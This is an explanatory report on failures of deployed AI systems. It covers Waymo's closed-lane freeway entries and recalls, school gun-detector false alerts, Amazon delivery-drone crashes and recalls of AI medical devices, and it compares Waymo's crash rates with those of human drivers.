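A simple model shows how the two explanations are related. Let *q* be the software's estimate of the probability that the next lane is closed, *K* the penalty for entering a closed lane, and *H* the penalty for staying behind the other hazard. The car moves over when:

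q × K < H

If *K* is 20 and *H* is 8, the car will cross the cones whenever *q* is below 0.4. Engineers could correct the priorities by raising *K* to 80, so that the car crosses only when *q* is below 0.1. But if the software barely recognises the cones and puts *q* at 0.02, the car will still cross, because 0.02 × 80 is 1.6, which is less than *H*. Raising *K* much further could make a car brake hard for a single stray cone in fast traffic instead of changing lanes. A learned planner may have no explicit penalties, but it has to make the same trade-off.

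Waymo's repair addressed both explanations. According to the amended report Waymo filed in July, the new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be inside one. The company also improved its information about planned closures and made remote assistants better able to help. It updated the fleet between 16 and 29 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June, before the last cars had the update. The return seems to have been gradual, since *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported it only on 29 July.

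### The autumn entries and California's ban

The table lists the known entries into closed lanes and what Waymo had changed beforehand:

| Date in 2026 | Entries | Most recent change before them |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | None reported |
| 18 May | 7 | Better information about closures, after the April entries |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Recall software, June |
| 9 November | 3 | Tighter operating limits, 6 November |

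On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Video showed an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

The June repair may not have applied to the second incident. Waymo had described an improved response to emergency vehicles "when the AV detects that it may be in a construction zone", but patrol cars can slow traffic where there are no roadworks. A repair designed around the circumstances of earlier incidents can leave the same weakness in place elsewhere.

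Waymo restricted its freeway operations on 6 November to keep cars away from closed lanes. Three days later, three cars drove into a zone marked with cones, and Waymo added further limits on 10 and 11 November, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong about the later recall filing. These limits, like the restrictions meant to keep cars out of floods, work only if the company knows where the hazard is.

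On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo's from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department noted that the latest entries into construction zones had come despite an earlier restriction and after corrective action, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all five of its freeway markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, but continued testing there with trained staff behind the wheel, according to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.

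Waymo filed a new recall on 19 November, covering 4,488 vehicles. The company said it was still working on the remedy for closed lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. On 30 November, Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, still described that remedy as unfinished. But Andrew Hawkins, an editor at the Verge, said in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026) that Waymo had already sent its cars an update for these problems. He may have meant a second recall, also filed on 19 November, for which the update was complete.

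Hawkins also pointed out that delays in remote help matter more at freeway speed. A car at 70 miles per hour covers about 31 metres a second, so it travels over 300 metres if an assistant takes ten seconds to understand the scene and answer. An assistant can do little to prevent a car from entering a closed lane, but may help it leave sooner. Slowing the car automatically, as the June software was meant to do, makes more sense as a first response.

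### An incomplete repair or a new fault?

The June repair did not achieve its purpose, since cars went on entering closed lanes. It is harder to tell whether it reduced the problem. There were 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. Both periods begin and end with an incident, which exaggerates the rate. Waymo had also restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, and Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that it expanded its California service area in August. The rate per closure would have fallen by more than half if cars passed twice as many roadworks in the autumn, but it could have risen if they passed fewer. There is no published figure for how many closures the cars handled correctly.

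Waymo could check whether the same fault had returned by running the sensor recordings from 18 May through the software its cars were using in October. If the simulated car still drove between the cones, the repair had failed on the case that prompted it. If the car stayed in its lane, the repair had worked for that arrangement of cones, and the October entries came from arrangements it did not cover. The result would be less certain because the replay would have to let the simulated car move differently from the real one. Waymo may well have done this, but it has not published the results.

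The answer affects how we count failure modes. A car in a closed lane poses the same danger to a road worker in May and in November, but an engineer may treat the two incidents as separate faults with separate causes. Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* quotes the DMV on "recurrent incursions" into construction zones and also reports Waymo's statement to CNN in June that the problems were largely isolated. CNN had by then collected hundreds of reports of dangerous manoeuvres. Incidents can be isolated, in that each has its own cause, and still repeatedly expose road workers to the same danger.

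Neither recall supports the idea that untested combinations of many conditions caused the freeway entries. The Phoenix cars failed under one condition, when they missed signs for planned closures. The Bay Area failures may have required two, cones on one side and another hazard in the car's own lane. Roadworks are common, and Waymo considered them from the start. The difficulty seems to be that their appearance varies so much, with cones, signs, patrol cars and lorries in different positions every night. As with the plastic bag in the rain, a learned model that passes a test on one closed lane may still fail on another.

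### An officer hidden by passing cars

The other recall of 19 November began with a collision in May at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic by hand. According to Tiền Phong, the Waymo car obeyed the officer's signal to stop, but crossing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. When the junction ahead looked clear, the car set off without permission and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction. Waymo found that its software did not reliably keep following a command once the person who gave it was out of sight. The company linked no other collision to the fault.

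This interaction fault needed two conditions, a hand signal and a blocked view. The car would have passed a test of either alone, but a test of both together could have exposed the fault, as with the microwave oven that failed only at one combination of power and time. The list of conditions would also need to include their order, because the car had to detect the signal before its view of the officer was blocked.

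Waymo's software stopped accounting for an officer it could no longer see. This was the reverse of the error behind Cruise's collision with the articulated bus, in which the software relied too much on the part of the bus it could no longer see. A general instruction to give hidden things more weight would have helped Waymo's software but made Cruise's error worse. Waymo completed its update on 6 November, about six months after the collision, and no later incident of this kind has been reported. However, Rivers wrote about the recall less than a month after the update, and because the fault had led to only one known collision, a month without another is weak evidence that the repair worked.

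### Identical cars make the same mistake

The cars entered freeway closures in groups. Five did so in Phoenix on one day, seven in the Bay Area on another, and three on each of two days in November. The first 13 entries fell on only three dates, which would be very unlikely if they were independent.

The obvious explanation is common-mode failure, in which one cause makes many copies fail together. Suppose one human driver in 100 enters a closure by mistake. If drivers make mistakes independently, the chance that seven particular drivers all enter it is 0.01^7, or one in 100 trillion. Real drivers are less independent, because badly placed cones confuse many people and some drivers follow the car in front. But seven cars with the same software, approaching the same cones in similar light, are almost certain to do the same thing. Waymo does not say whether all seven cars on 18 May entered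 at the same place, so the cones may have differed more than this example assumes.

For the same reason, a second Waymo car sent to check whether a lane was open would probably misread the cones too, so it is a poor backup for the first. Replacing the sensors may not help either. According to Rivers, the November recall covers both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system, which carry different cameras. The recall does not show that cars of both generations entered closed lanes, but Waymo evidently did not consider the newer ones safe from the fault.

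Common-mode failure changes how failures cluster without changing the average rate. Suppose each of 1,000 cars breaks down on one day in 1,000. If the breakdowns are independent, about one car will break down per day, and six or more will do so on only about one day in 1,700. If the breakdowns all share one cause, no cars will break down on 999 days and all 1,000 will on the remaining day. Each car fails equally often in both cases, but a company that can rescue five cars a day will almost always keep up in the first case and will leave 995 cars stranded on the day they all fail in the second.

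Companies can limit the damage from a bad update by installing it in a few cars first. This catches frequent faults, but rare ones can still reach the whole fleet. Waymo released the software with the school-bus fault on 20 August but did not deploy it broadly until mid-September, and it knows of no incident before 22 September. A small trial could easily have missed the fault, for which the whole fleet later received 12 citations in about seven weeks. At that rate, 5% of the cars using the new version for four weeks would receive about a third of a citation on average, with a 70% chance of none.

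Identical software also has a large advantage because one correction repairs every car. Waymo needed 12 days to change how over 3,000 cars behaved at school buses. No campaign could retrain 3,000 human drivers as quickly.

### When every car asks for help at once

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco caused the same problem for many Waymo cars at once. CBS News lists cars shutting down during the outage among the company's problems in the city. With the traffic lights dark, cars asked remote assistants for help. One request is easy to handle, but so many arrived together that cars had to wait in the street for answers.

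A made-up example shows how quickly this can happen. A company has 1,000 cars and 20 assistants, who can each answer two requests a minute, or 40 in total. On an ordinary day, each car requests help once an hour, which produces about 17 requests a minute, so the company has more than twice the staff it needs.

Then the lights fail, and each moving car meets a junction that it wants to ask about every eight minutes. At first, 125 requests arrive each minute and the queue grows. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue stops growing when the cars still moving produce only as many requests as the assistants can answer:

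moving cars ÷ 8 = 40

This gives 320 moving cars. The other 680 are standing still, and each waits about 17 minutes for an answer. The example leaves out the cars that would be blocked behind those stuck at junctions.

No lasting queue forms with 320 cars or fewer, but a fleet of 1,000 has 680 cars stuck in the queue, and a fleet of 2,000 has 1,680. Doubling the fleet from 1,000 to 2,000 therefore multiplies the number of stuck cars by about two and a half. This shows that failures can grow faster than the system, even without a software fault. Once the assistants are fully occupied, each extra car adds one more to the queue, so the growth is linear, not exponential.

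The outage fits Perrow's theory better than any of the recalls do. The cars followed a cautious rule and the assistants answered as fast as they could, but cars that were miles apart depended on the same remote centre. A traffic jam formed in a similar way around some 20 Cruise cars that had lost contact with their remote centre, though the cause was a failed connection rather than a queue for assistance. A test of a single car would not reproduce either jam, however many junctions the car crossed.

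Hiring more assistants helps, but the company in the example would need more than 60 to prevent a queue during the outage, and most would have nothing to do on other days. It could instead let cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and cross without asking. If this halved the requests, 640 cars would keep moving instead of 320, and the wait would fall from 17 minutes to nine. But the cars would then cross some junctions without the check that the company had thought they needed.

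## Failures in schools, delivery drones and hospitals

Waymo's cars request human help only when the software's confidence is low. In schools, people check every alert from gun detectors, while a delivery drone may have to correct its own errors within seconds. Hospitals use AI to help interpret scans and measurements. Errors can injure people in all three settings, which therefore help show whether the problems of driverless cars are specific to driving.

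### A cancelled alert that still brought the police

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen was chatting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He told The Baltimore Banner that he had finished a bag of crisps and put the bag in his pocket. Minutes later, police officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him, but found only the bag.

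A detection system called Omnilert searches images from the school's cameras for guns. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline. Omnilert issued an alert at 7:04 p.m. Two of the district's safety officials and a facilitator from the county police reviewed the alert and cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17, the principal nonetheless reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23, 17 minutes after the cancellation.

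Maryland's inspector general for education investigated how this happened, and The Baltimore Banner reported the findings. The alert went to five people in the school system and ten in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the picture. The cancellation came as another text message, which somebody zooming in on a phone could overlook. The principal tried to reach the safety staff and spoke to the police, and noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

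The report that reached the first officer also left out the doubt about the picture. Omnilert flags an object that might be a gun and leaves the judgement to a person, but the officer was responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. He might have approached differently if he had known that three people had already cancelled the alert.

Accounts differ on what caused the false alert. A company spokesperson said the lighting on the crisp bag and other problems with the image made the bag look like a gun. The inspector general's report instead attributes the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an unidentified item near his hip. If the report is right, a phone or keys held the same way could trigger the same error, and training the software on crisp bags would not fix it.

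The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software analyzes moving objects and does not use data on race. But a detector given no information about race can still make more errors with some groups than others. Checking for this would require comparing false-alert rates across groups. Allen's grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police if the students had been white, a question that examining the software cannot answer.

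### Why most gun alerts are false

The district says Omnilert uses over 7,000 cameras, while the inspector general counted 9,500. According to The Baltimore Banner, the system has sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. A detector can have this record even if it is right about almost every image, because guns are rare.

Suppose the cameras produce 100 million images, of which ten show a gun. The detector recognises 99% of the guns and wrongly flags one gun-free image in 100,000. We should expect 9.9 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. In general, if *π* is the share of images that show a gun, *s* the share of guns that the detector recognises, and *f* the share of gun-free images that it wrongly flags, then:

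share of alerts that are correct = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Here the answer is about 1%, although the detector is right about 99.999% of the images. Large improvements in the detector still leave many false alerts:

| Gun-free images wrongly flagged | Expected false alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 | 50% |

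If the district doubled its cameras and the new ones filmed similar scenes, it should expect twice as many true alerts and twice as many false ones, so the share of false alerts would stay the same. False alerts therefore grow in proportion to use, even though the number of possible images of a school is enormous.

Human review removes most of the false alerts. Suppose reviewers confirm 95% of the real guns and wrongly confirm 1% of the false alerts. In the first row of the table, the police would then receive about nine real reports and ten false ones. If somebody also overlooked one in every hundred cancellations and called the police anyway, the number of false reports would double to about twenty, with no change in the detector or the reviewers.

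The false reports matter because armed officers act on them. Omnilert also prompted a police search of Parkville High School, in the same county, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1267*. Staff moved students to a supervised area while officers searched, and the officers found no weapon.

A school could reduce false alerts by requiring the detector to be more confident before it sends an alert, but the detector would then miss more guns. Detectors already miss some. In January 2025, a shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville killed one student and wounded others. Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026) reports that the school had a working AI gun detector, which issued no alert before the gunfire began. A survivor has since sued. One missed shooting is not enough to estimate how often detectors miss guns, but it shows that false alerts alone do not measure a detector's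 reliability.

### A clarinet that people misread too

On 9 December 2025, a different detection system, ZeroEyes, flagged a student at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. According to News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025), the boy wore camouflage and held a clarinet as if it were a shouldered rifle. Reason's *Brickbat* (2025) reports that human reviewers confirmed the threat and alerted the police. The school went into lockdown.

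The AI alert that locked down a school described a man in camouflage with a "suspected weapon pointed down the hallway", according to Zalaznick's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (The Washington Post, 2025). An officer searched classrooms but could not find the man or hear any commotion. Dispatchers then told the officer that, on closer review of the image, the rifle might be a band instrument.

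The reviewers at Kenwood were right, but their correction did not reach the principal in time, so stricter review would have made no difference there. It might have prevented the lockdown in Oviedo, Florida, where the reviewers were wrong and a second look at the picture corrected the mistake after the police had arrived.

The reviewers in Florida were a weak check on the detector because they judged the same misleading scene it had. A view from another camera, or from a few seconds later, would have been a more independent check. Reviewers also have a reason to confirm doubtful images. If they consider a missed gun far worse than a false alarm, they should call the police even when the object is probably harmless, much as a car should stop for water that is probably shallow.

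A clarinet is an ordinary object in a school, but the boy's clothing and the way he held the clarinet made an unusual combination. A test with a clarinet in its normal playing position might well have found nothing wrong. The case was not easy for people either, since trained reviewers made the same mistake as the software.

### Two drones that switched off in the air

Shortly before 10 a.m. on 16 December 2024, an Amazon MK30 delivery drone dropped a package at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, and flew back to land. At 217 feet (66 metres) above the ground, it cut the power to its six propellers and fell. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same at 183 feet. *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, cites NTSB documents showing that faulty lidar readings led the software to treat the drones as having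 landed, after an update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain.

DroneDJ (2025) adds that the update had made the lidar more sensitive. This could explain the error, because a more sensitive lidar detects weaker reflections. If the software treated reflections from raindrops just below the drone as the ground, it would have calculated a height close to zero.

However, the evidence about rain conflicts. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that, according to the NTSB's final report, there was no rain in the area that day. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* gives the NTSB's probable cause for one of the crashes as an improper altitude indication from a recent software update. It does not mention rain. The same record lists the weather as good enough for pilots to fly by sight, but this does not rule out a light shower. The evidence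 that the update contributed is therefore much stronger than the evidence that rain did.

The crashes closely resemble the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software also shut down its engines in the air after a false sign of landing. A plausibility check might have saved the drones. Even in free fall, a drone needs about 3.7 seconds to drop 66 metres, so software could reject a sudden reading that the drone had landed. The check would help less if the false height reading had fallen gradually, as a correct reading does during a real landing.

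### What the missing switches might have done

Amazon's previous drone, the MK27, had two metal prongs underneath, called squat switches, which moved when they touched the ground. One of Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that the MK27 registered a landing only if at least two of its three sensors, the lidar and the two switches, detected one. Amazon left the switches off the MK30. Three people told Bloomberg that the switches might have prevented the crashes, but the NTSB did not mention them in its finding of probable cause.

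If the source described the rule correctly, a false lidar reading alone could not have shut down an MK27 in flight, because both switches would have shown that it was still in the air. Suppose each sensor gives a false sign of landing on one flight in 1,000, independently of the others. The chance that at least two do so on the same flight is:

3p²(1 − p) + p³

With *p* = 0.001, this is about three in a million, over 300 times lower than the chance for the lidar alone. If ice or mud jams both switches on one flight in 10,000, so that they outvote a correct lidar reading, the combined risk rises to about one in 9,700, still nearly ten times lower than for the lidar alone. Contact sensors can also give false readings, as those on the Mars lander's legs did, so the software's other checks matter too.

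Removing the switches made the landing system simpler by Haug and colleagues' measure. But if the lidar was the only remaining check, removing them also made a wrong reading more dangerous. This is similar to the washing machine losing its cloudiness sensor, except that the switches would have exposed a mistake in another reading.

Amazon rejects this account. A spokesperson called it irresponsible to assume that the old sensors would have prevented the crashes. The spokesperson also said that the company had found ways to replicate those sensors and that the MK30 was safer and more reliable than earlier drones. If software replaced the switches, the MK30 had fewer parts but may not have been simpler overall. Amazon's aims had also changed. It had designed the MK27 to be able to land in customers' gardens, whereas the MK30 drops packages from about 13 feet.

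A fair comparison would require the crash rates of both models in similar flights. Crashes at a test range cannot provide those rates, because Amazon deliberately pushes its drones beyond their limits there. According to FLYING, the December flights were tests of a software upgrade, so the fault appeared in testing before anybody was hurt.

Amazon paused deliveries the following month over a related problem. Amazon wrote that dust around Phoenix could interfere with an altitude sensor in extremely rare cases, although it had caused no safety problem in flight. The company had expected more dust there than elsewhere and had designed the drone for it, but the effect was worse than expected. On 12 March 2025, regulators approved a test plan covering changes to the altitude sensing, according to FLYING's *Amazon Drone Delivery is Back in Action*. Amazon later told Bloomberg that it used several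 sensor inputs so that a single wrong lidar reading could not cause an accident. Its remedy was to add checks, which makes the system more complex.

More testing did not prevent further accidents. In October 2025, two MK30s hit the same crane boom in Tolleson, Arizona, the second while the crane's operator was investigating the first collision. This happened although Amazon had tested the drone with a crane in its path, and Amazon's planning system routes flights around known obstacles. Like the pair of crashes in Oregon, these look like a common-mode failure. In November, another MK30 clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, but landed safely. Cables, like the chains that Waymo's cars hit, are thin and hard to detect.

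### What recalls of medical devices can show

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised hundreds of medical devices that use AI, most of them for radiology. The recall and injury reports it receives cover far more products than the drone and school incidents do. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 devices authorised by November 2024 and found that 60 of them, or about 6%, had a total of 182 recall events. The most common cause was errors in diagnosis or measurement, followed by delays or loss of function. The American Hospital Association summarises these results in *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

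About 43% of the recalls took place within a year of authorisation, possibly because testing before sale misses faults that hospitals soon discover. But many of the devices may have been too new to have had a recall after their first year. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* states that one issue can produce several recall numbers, so the number of recalls also overstates the number of separate faults.

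Tinglong Dai, the study's lead author, told MedTech Dive that the vast majority of recalled devices had not undergone clinical trials. This means little unless we know how many of the devices that were not recalled had. Hayes (2025) reports in *Study* that 505 of 903 AI devices (56%) had clinical performance studies available when the FDA cleared them.

In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) also examined 903 devices and found that those with missing information about clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. This may be because clinical studies expose faults before sale. Companies that publish good evidence may also be more careful in other ways, in which case requiring a study would help less than the comparison suggests.

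Ren and colleagues also estimated that devices with incorrect use had 3.33 times the recall rate of others at any given time. The estimate is based on few devices, and its 95% interval runs from 0.97 to 10.71, so the data are compatible with anything from no difference to a tenfold one. A company may also discover incorrect use only while investigating a fault, which would make incorrect use and faults appear together more often.

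Like the recall reports on driverless cars, these figures leave out how often each device worked safely, so a good device in wide use may have more recalls than a bad one that is rarely used. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, studied the FDA's main database of injury and malfunction reports, which has a similar limit. A scanner that stops working is easy to report, but if both the software and the doctor miss a tumour, there may be no report.

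### The same tool in a different hospital

Medical software can also perform worse without any change in the software or its complexity. Suppose a tool recognises 90% of patients with a disease and correctly clears 90% of those without it. At the hospital that developed it, 20% of patients have the disease, so 69% of its positive results are correct. At a second hospital, only 2% have the disease, so only about 16% of positive results are correct. Most of the tool's warnings there would be false, for the same reason that most gun alerts are false.

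The tool may also recognise the disease less well. If the first hospital uses a portable X-ray machine mainly for its sickest patients, a model can learn to associate that machine's images with disease, just as the wolf detector associated snow with wolves. That association doesn't help at a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone. The Camelyon17 tissue images come from several hospitals and are used to test this kind of change. Larger classifiers did no better on them. The remedy is therefore probably more varied data or a test at each new hospital, not simply a bigger or smaller model.

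### Complexity, setting and the links between people

The failures in the three settings appear to have different causes. Moving to a new environment contributed to the dust problem and is a known danger for medical software. The December drone crashes followed a software update, and the drones had too little to check a bad reading against. At Kenwood, the decisive failure was in communication between the reviewers and the principal. None of these cases shows that a smaller model would have done better.

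Another kind of complexity did matter at Kenwood. As in Perrow's theory, people following their own procedures together produced a result nobody wanted. The detector passed on a doubtful image, the reviewers cancelled the alert, and the school's police officer followed the after-hours routine. Each additional recipient made a real alert less likely to go unnoticed, but also added another way for a cancelled one to reach the police.

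Suppose each recipient has a 1% chance of overlooking a cancellation and calling the police. With *n* independent recipients, the chance that at least one calls is:

1 − 0.99^n

This risk is 3% for three recipients and 14% for fifteen, so five times as many recipients produce slightly less than five times the risk. The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, and that staff view them in Omnilert's app instead of by text message. If the app showed a cancellation on the picture itself, and this cut each recipient's chance of a mistake to 0.1%, the risk with fifteen recipients would fall to 1.5%, half the original risk with three.

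## What crash rates show, and how many failures remain unseen

Incident reports from roads, schools and hospitals leave out how often the same system worked. Waymo's driverless taxis are an exception because the company publishes both the miles they drive and their crashes. Researchers can use these figures to test the claim that failures per mile rise as a system and its surroundings become more complex.

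### Three serious crashes instead of 58

The newest comparison from Waymo covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts every crash regardless of fault and sets the result beside an estimate for human drivers in the same areas:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
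|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

According to Potter, the company was still citing the 95% and 82% reductions in injury crashes when California barred its cars from freeways in November 2026.

We calculate from the published percentages that Waymo's cars were in about three crashes that seriously injured or killed somebody, while human drivers would have been in 58. For crashes with any injury, the numbers are 183 and 1,024. If we treat the human figures as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 85% to 99% for serious crashes and 79% to 85% for all injury crashes. The first interval is wider because it is based on only about three crashes.

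These intervals account for chance but not for missing data. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report records a serious injury or a death. It marks a case "unknown" if it has not obtained the report by publication. If five unknown cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall from 95% to 86%.

### How Waymo estimates the human rate

Waymo starts with police records of crashes involving passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways, divides the number of vehicles in crashes by the miles people drove, and then makes two adjustments.

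NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo divides the injury crash rate for human drivers by 0.68, which raises it by about 47%. Without this correction, Waymo's injury crash rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate. Waymo does not make this correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments.

The other adjustment allows for where in a city the cars drive. If *wᵢ* is the share of Waymo's miles in area *i*, and *rᵢ* is the human crash rate there, then:

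human benchmark = Σ wᵢ rᵢ

Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles in a city centre and two in the suburbs. If people drive 20% of their miles in the centre, the city's average is 2.8. A taxi fleet that drives 70% of its miles in the centre should be compared with a rate of 4.8. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day in the same way, because the public mileage data are annual averages.

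Comparisons can also go wrong by mixing up crashes and crashed vehicles. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's crash rate counts its crashed vehicles, so 3.3 is the right comparison. Measured against 1.9, a fleet that crashed exactly as often as human drivers would appear nearly 80% more dangerous.

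Two peer-reviewed papers by Kusano and colleagues, who work with Waymo, established most of this method. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) recounts that their 2024 paper covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. Their 2025 paper covered 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into 11 types. Waymo reports that the 2025 paper found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Peer reviewers can check whether a method is sound, but Waymo chose which comparisons to make.

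### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit research group funded by car insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers used the crash reports that companies filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates and events that were not crashes on public roads, which left 736 crashes. They then read the written accounts and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. An airbag deployment met this standard, but a complaint of pain from somebody who then left the scene did not. Only 22% of the crashes qualified.

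Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. With only 64 crashes, the 68% reduction has an interval of about 60% to 76%, even if every judgement about reporting was right. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports an 81% reduction in injury crashes, very close to the company's own figure.

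Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes to compare. The difference may be small in San Francisco partly because California's police records omit many crashes that only damage property. Waymo (2025) gave this as a reason for no longer featuring police-reported crashes on its safety page. However, Los Angeles is also in California, so incomplete records explain the gap between the two cities only if San Francisco's are less complete.

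Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the study. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes this as a limit, since freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. Including freeways in the human crash rate would not necessarily favour Waymo, though. If freeways carried 35% of human miles, excluding them would raise the human crash rate per mile by 20%.

### Newer cars and empty cars

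Some critics object that Waymo compares cars full of expensive sensors with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers. They think the result mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

Insurance claims provide a partial answer. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers in general, and 86% and 90% fewer than people driving recent cars (model years 2018 to 2021). The gap might be smaller for cars sold today, but better equipment in ordinary cars explains little of the difference in this study.

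Empty cars are a more serious complication, because a crash has fewer people to injure when one of the cars is empty. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carried no passenger in the third quarter of 2026. Jang compared 167 driverless crashes with human ones and found that somebody was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human crashes. When the driverless car had a passenger, somebody was injured in 44% of crashes, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap between the driverless and human injury rates.

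If carrying passengers in every Waymo car raised injury crashes in the same proportion as in Jang's sample, from 28% to 44%, the company's 82% reduction would shrink to about 72%. This correction is rough because Jang's crashes came from several companies and earlier years, and trips with passengers may use different roads. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments are also down by 82%. Empty cars therefore make the injury figures look somewhat better than they should, but they probably don't explain most of the reduction.

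### Other companies' cars

Outsiders cannot calculate a similar rate for the other companies' fleets. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator to publish its driverless mileage voluntarily. IIHS found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise and ten involving Amazon's Zoox. Ten crashes would be more than twice the human rate if Zoox's cars had driven one million miles, but a quarter of it if they had driven ten million.

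Jang studies the types of crashes driverless cars have, which doesn't require mileage data. A language model sorted the companies' written reports into standard crash types, and Jang compared the results with a national sample of police-reported crashes from 2021 to 2024. The share of crashes that involved a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on which crashes counted as reportable. Crashes in which one car turned across another's path also made up a smaller share. These shares can't show whether driverless cars crash less often, because the share of one type can shrink when other types become more common.

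Rear-end crashes are more informative. Human drivers, taken together, hit the car in front as often as another driver hits them from behind. Driverless cars hit the car in front about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind. Excluding the dominant operator, the number was 14, which suggests that other companies' cars also seldom cause such crashes, though the uncertainty interval ran from 0 to 45.

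A car that often brakes for shadows could produce the same pattern by causing other drivers to hit it. But Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human-driven cars. Needless braking may still cause some crashes, but evidently not enough to push the rate above the human one.

Waymo lists two single-vehicle injury crashes, compared with 72 expected from human drivers. This is relevant to misread objects because a car that misjudges a pole or gate often hits it without involving anyone else. But Waymo's recorded collisions with the pole, gates and chains injured nobody, so they aren't in that count.

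### Did the rate change as the service grew?

The overall comparison has barely changed while the mileage has almost tripled:

| Data up to | Driverless miles | Fewer serious-injury crashes | Fewer injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Nearly 100 million | 91% | 80% |
| December 2025 | 170.7 million | 92% | 82% |
| March 2026 | Over 220 million | 94% | 82% |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 95% | 82% |

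The mid-2025 figures come from an analysis by neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin, which eWeek reported in *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025). The March figures come from Waymo (2026) and were the first to include Atlanta.

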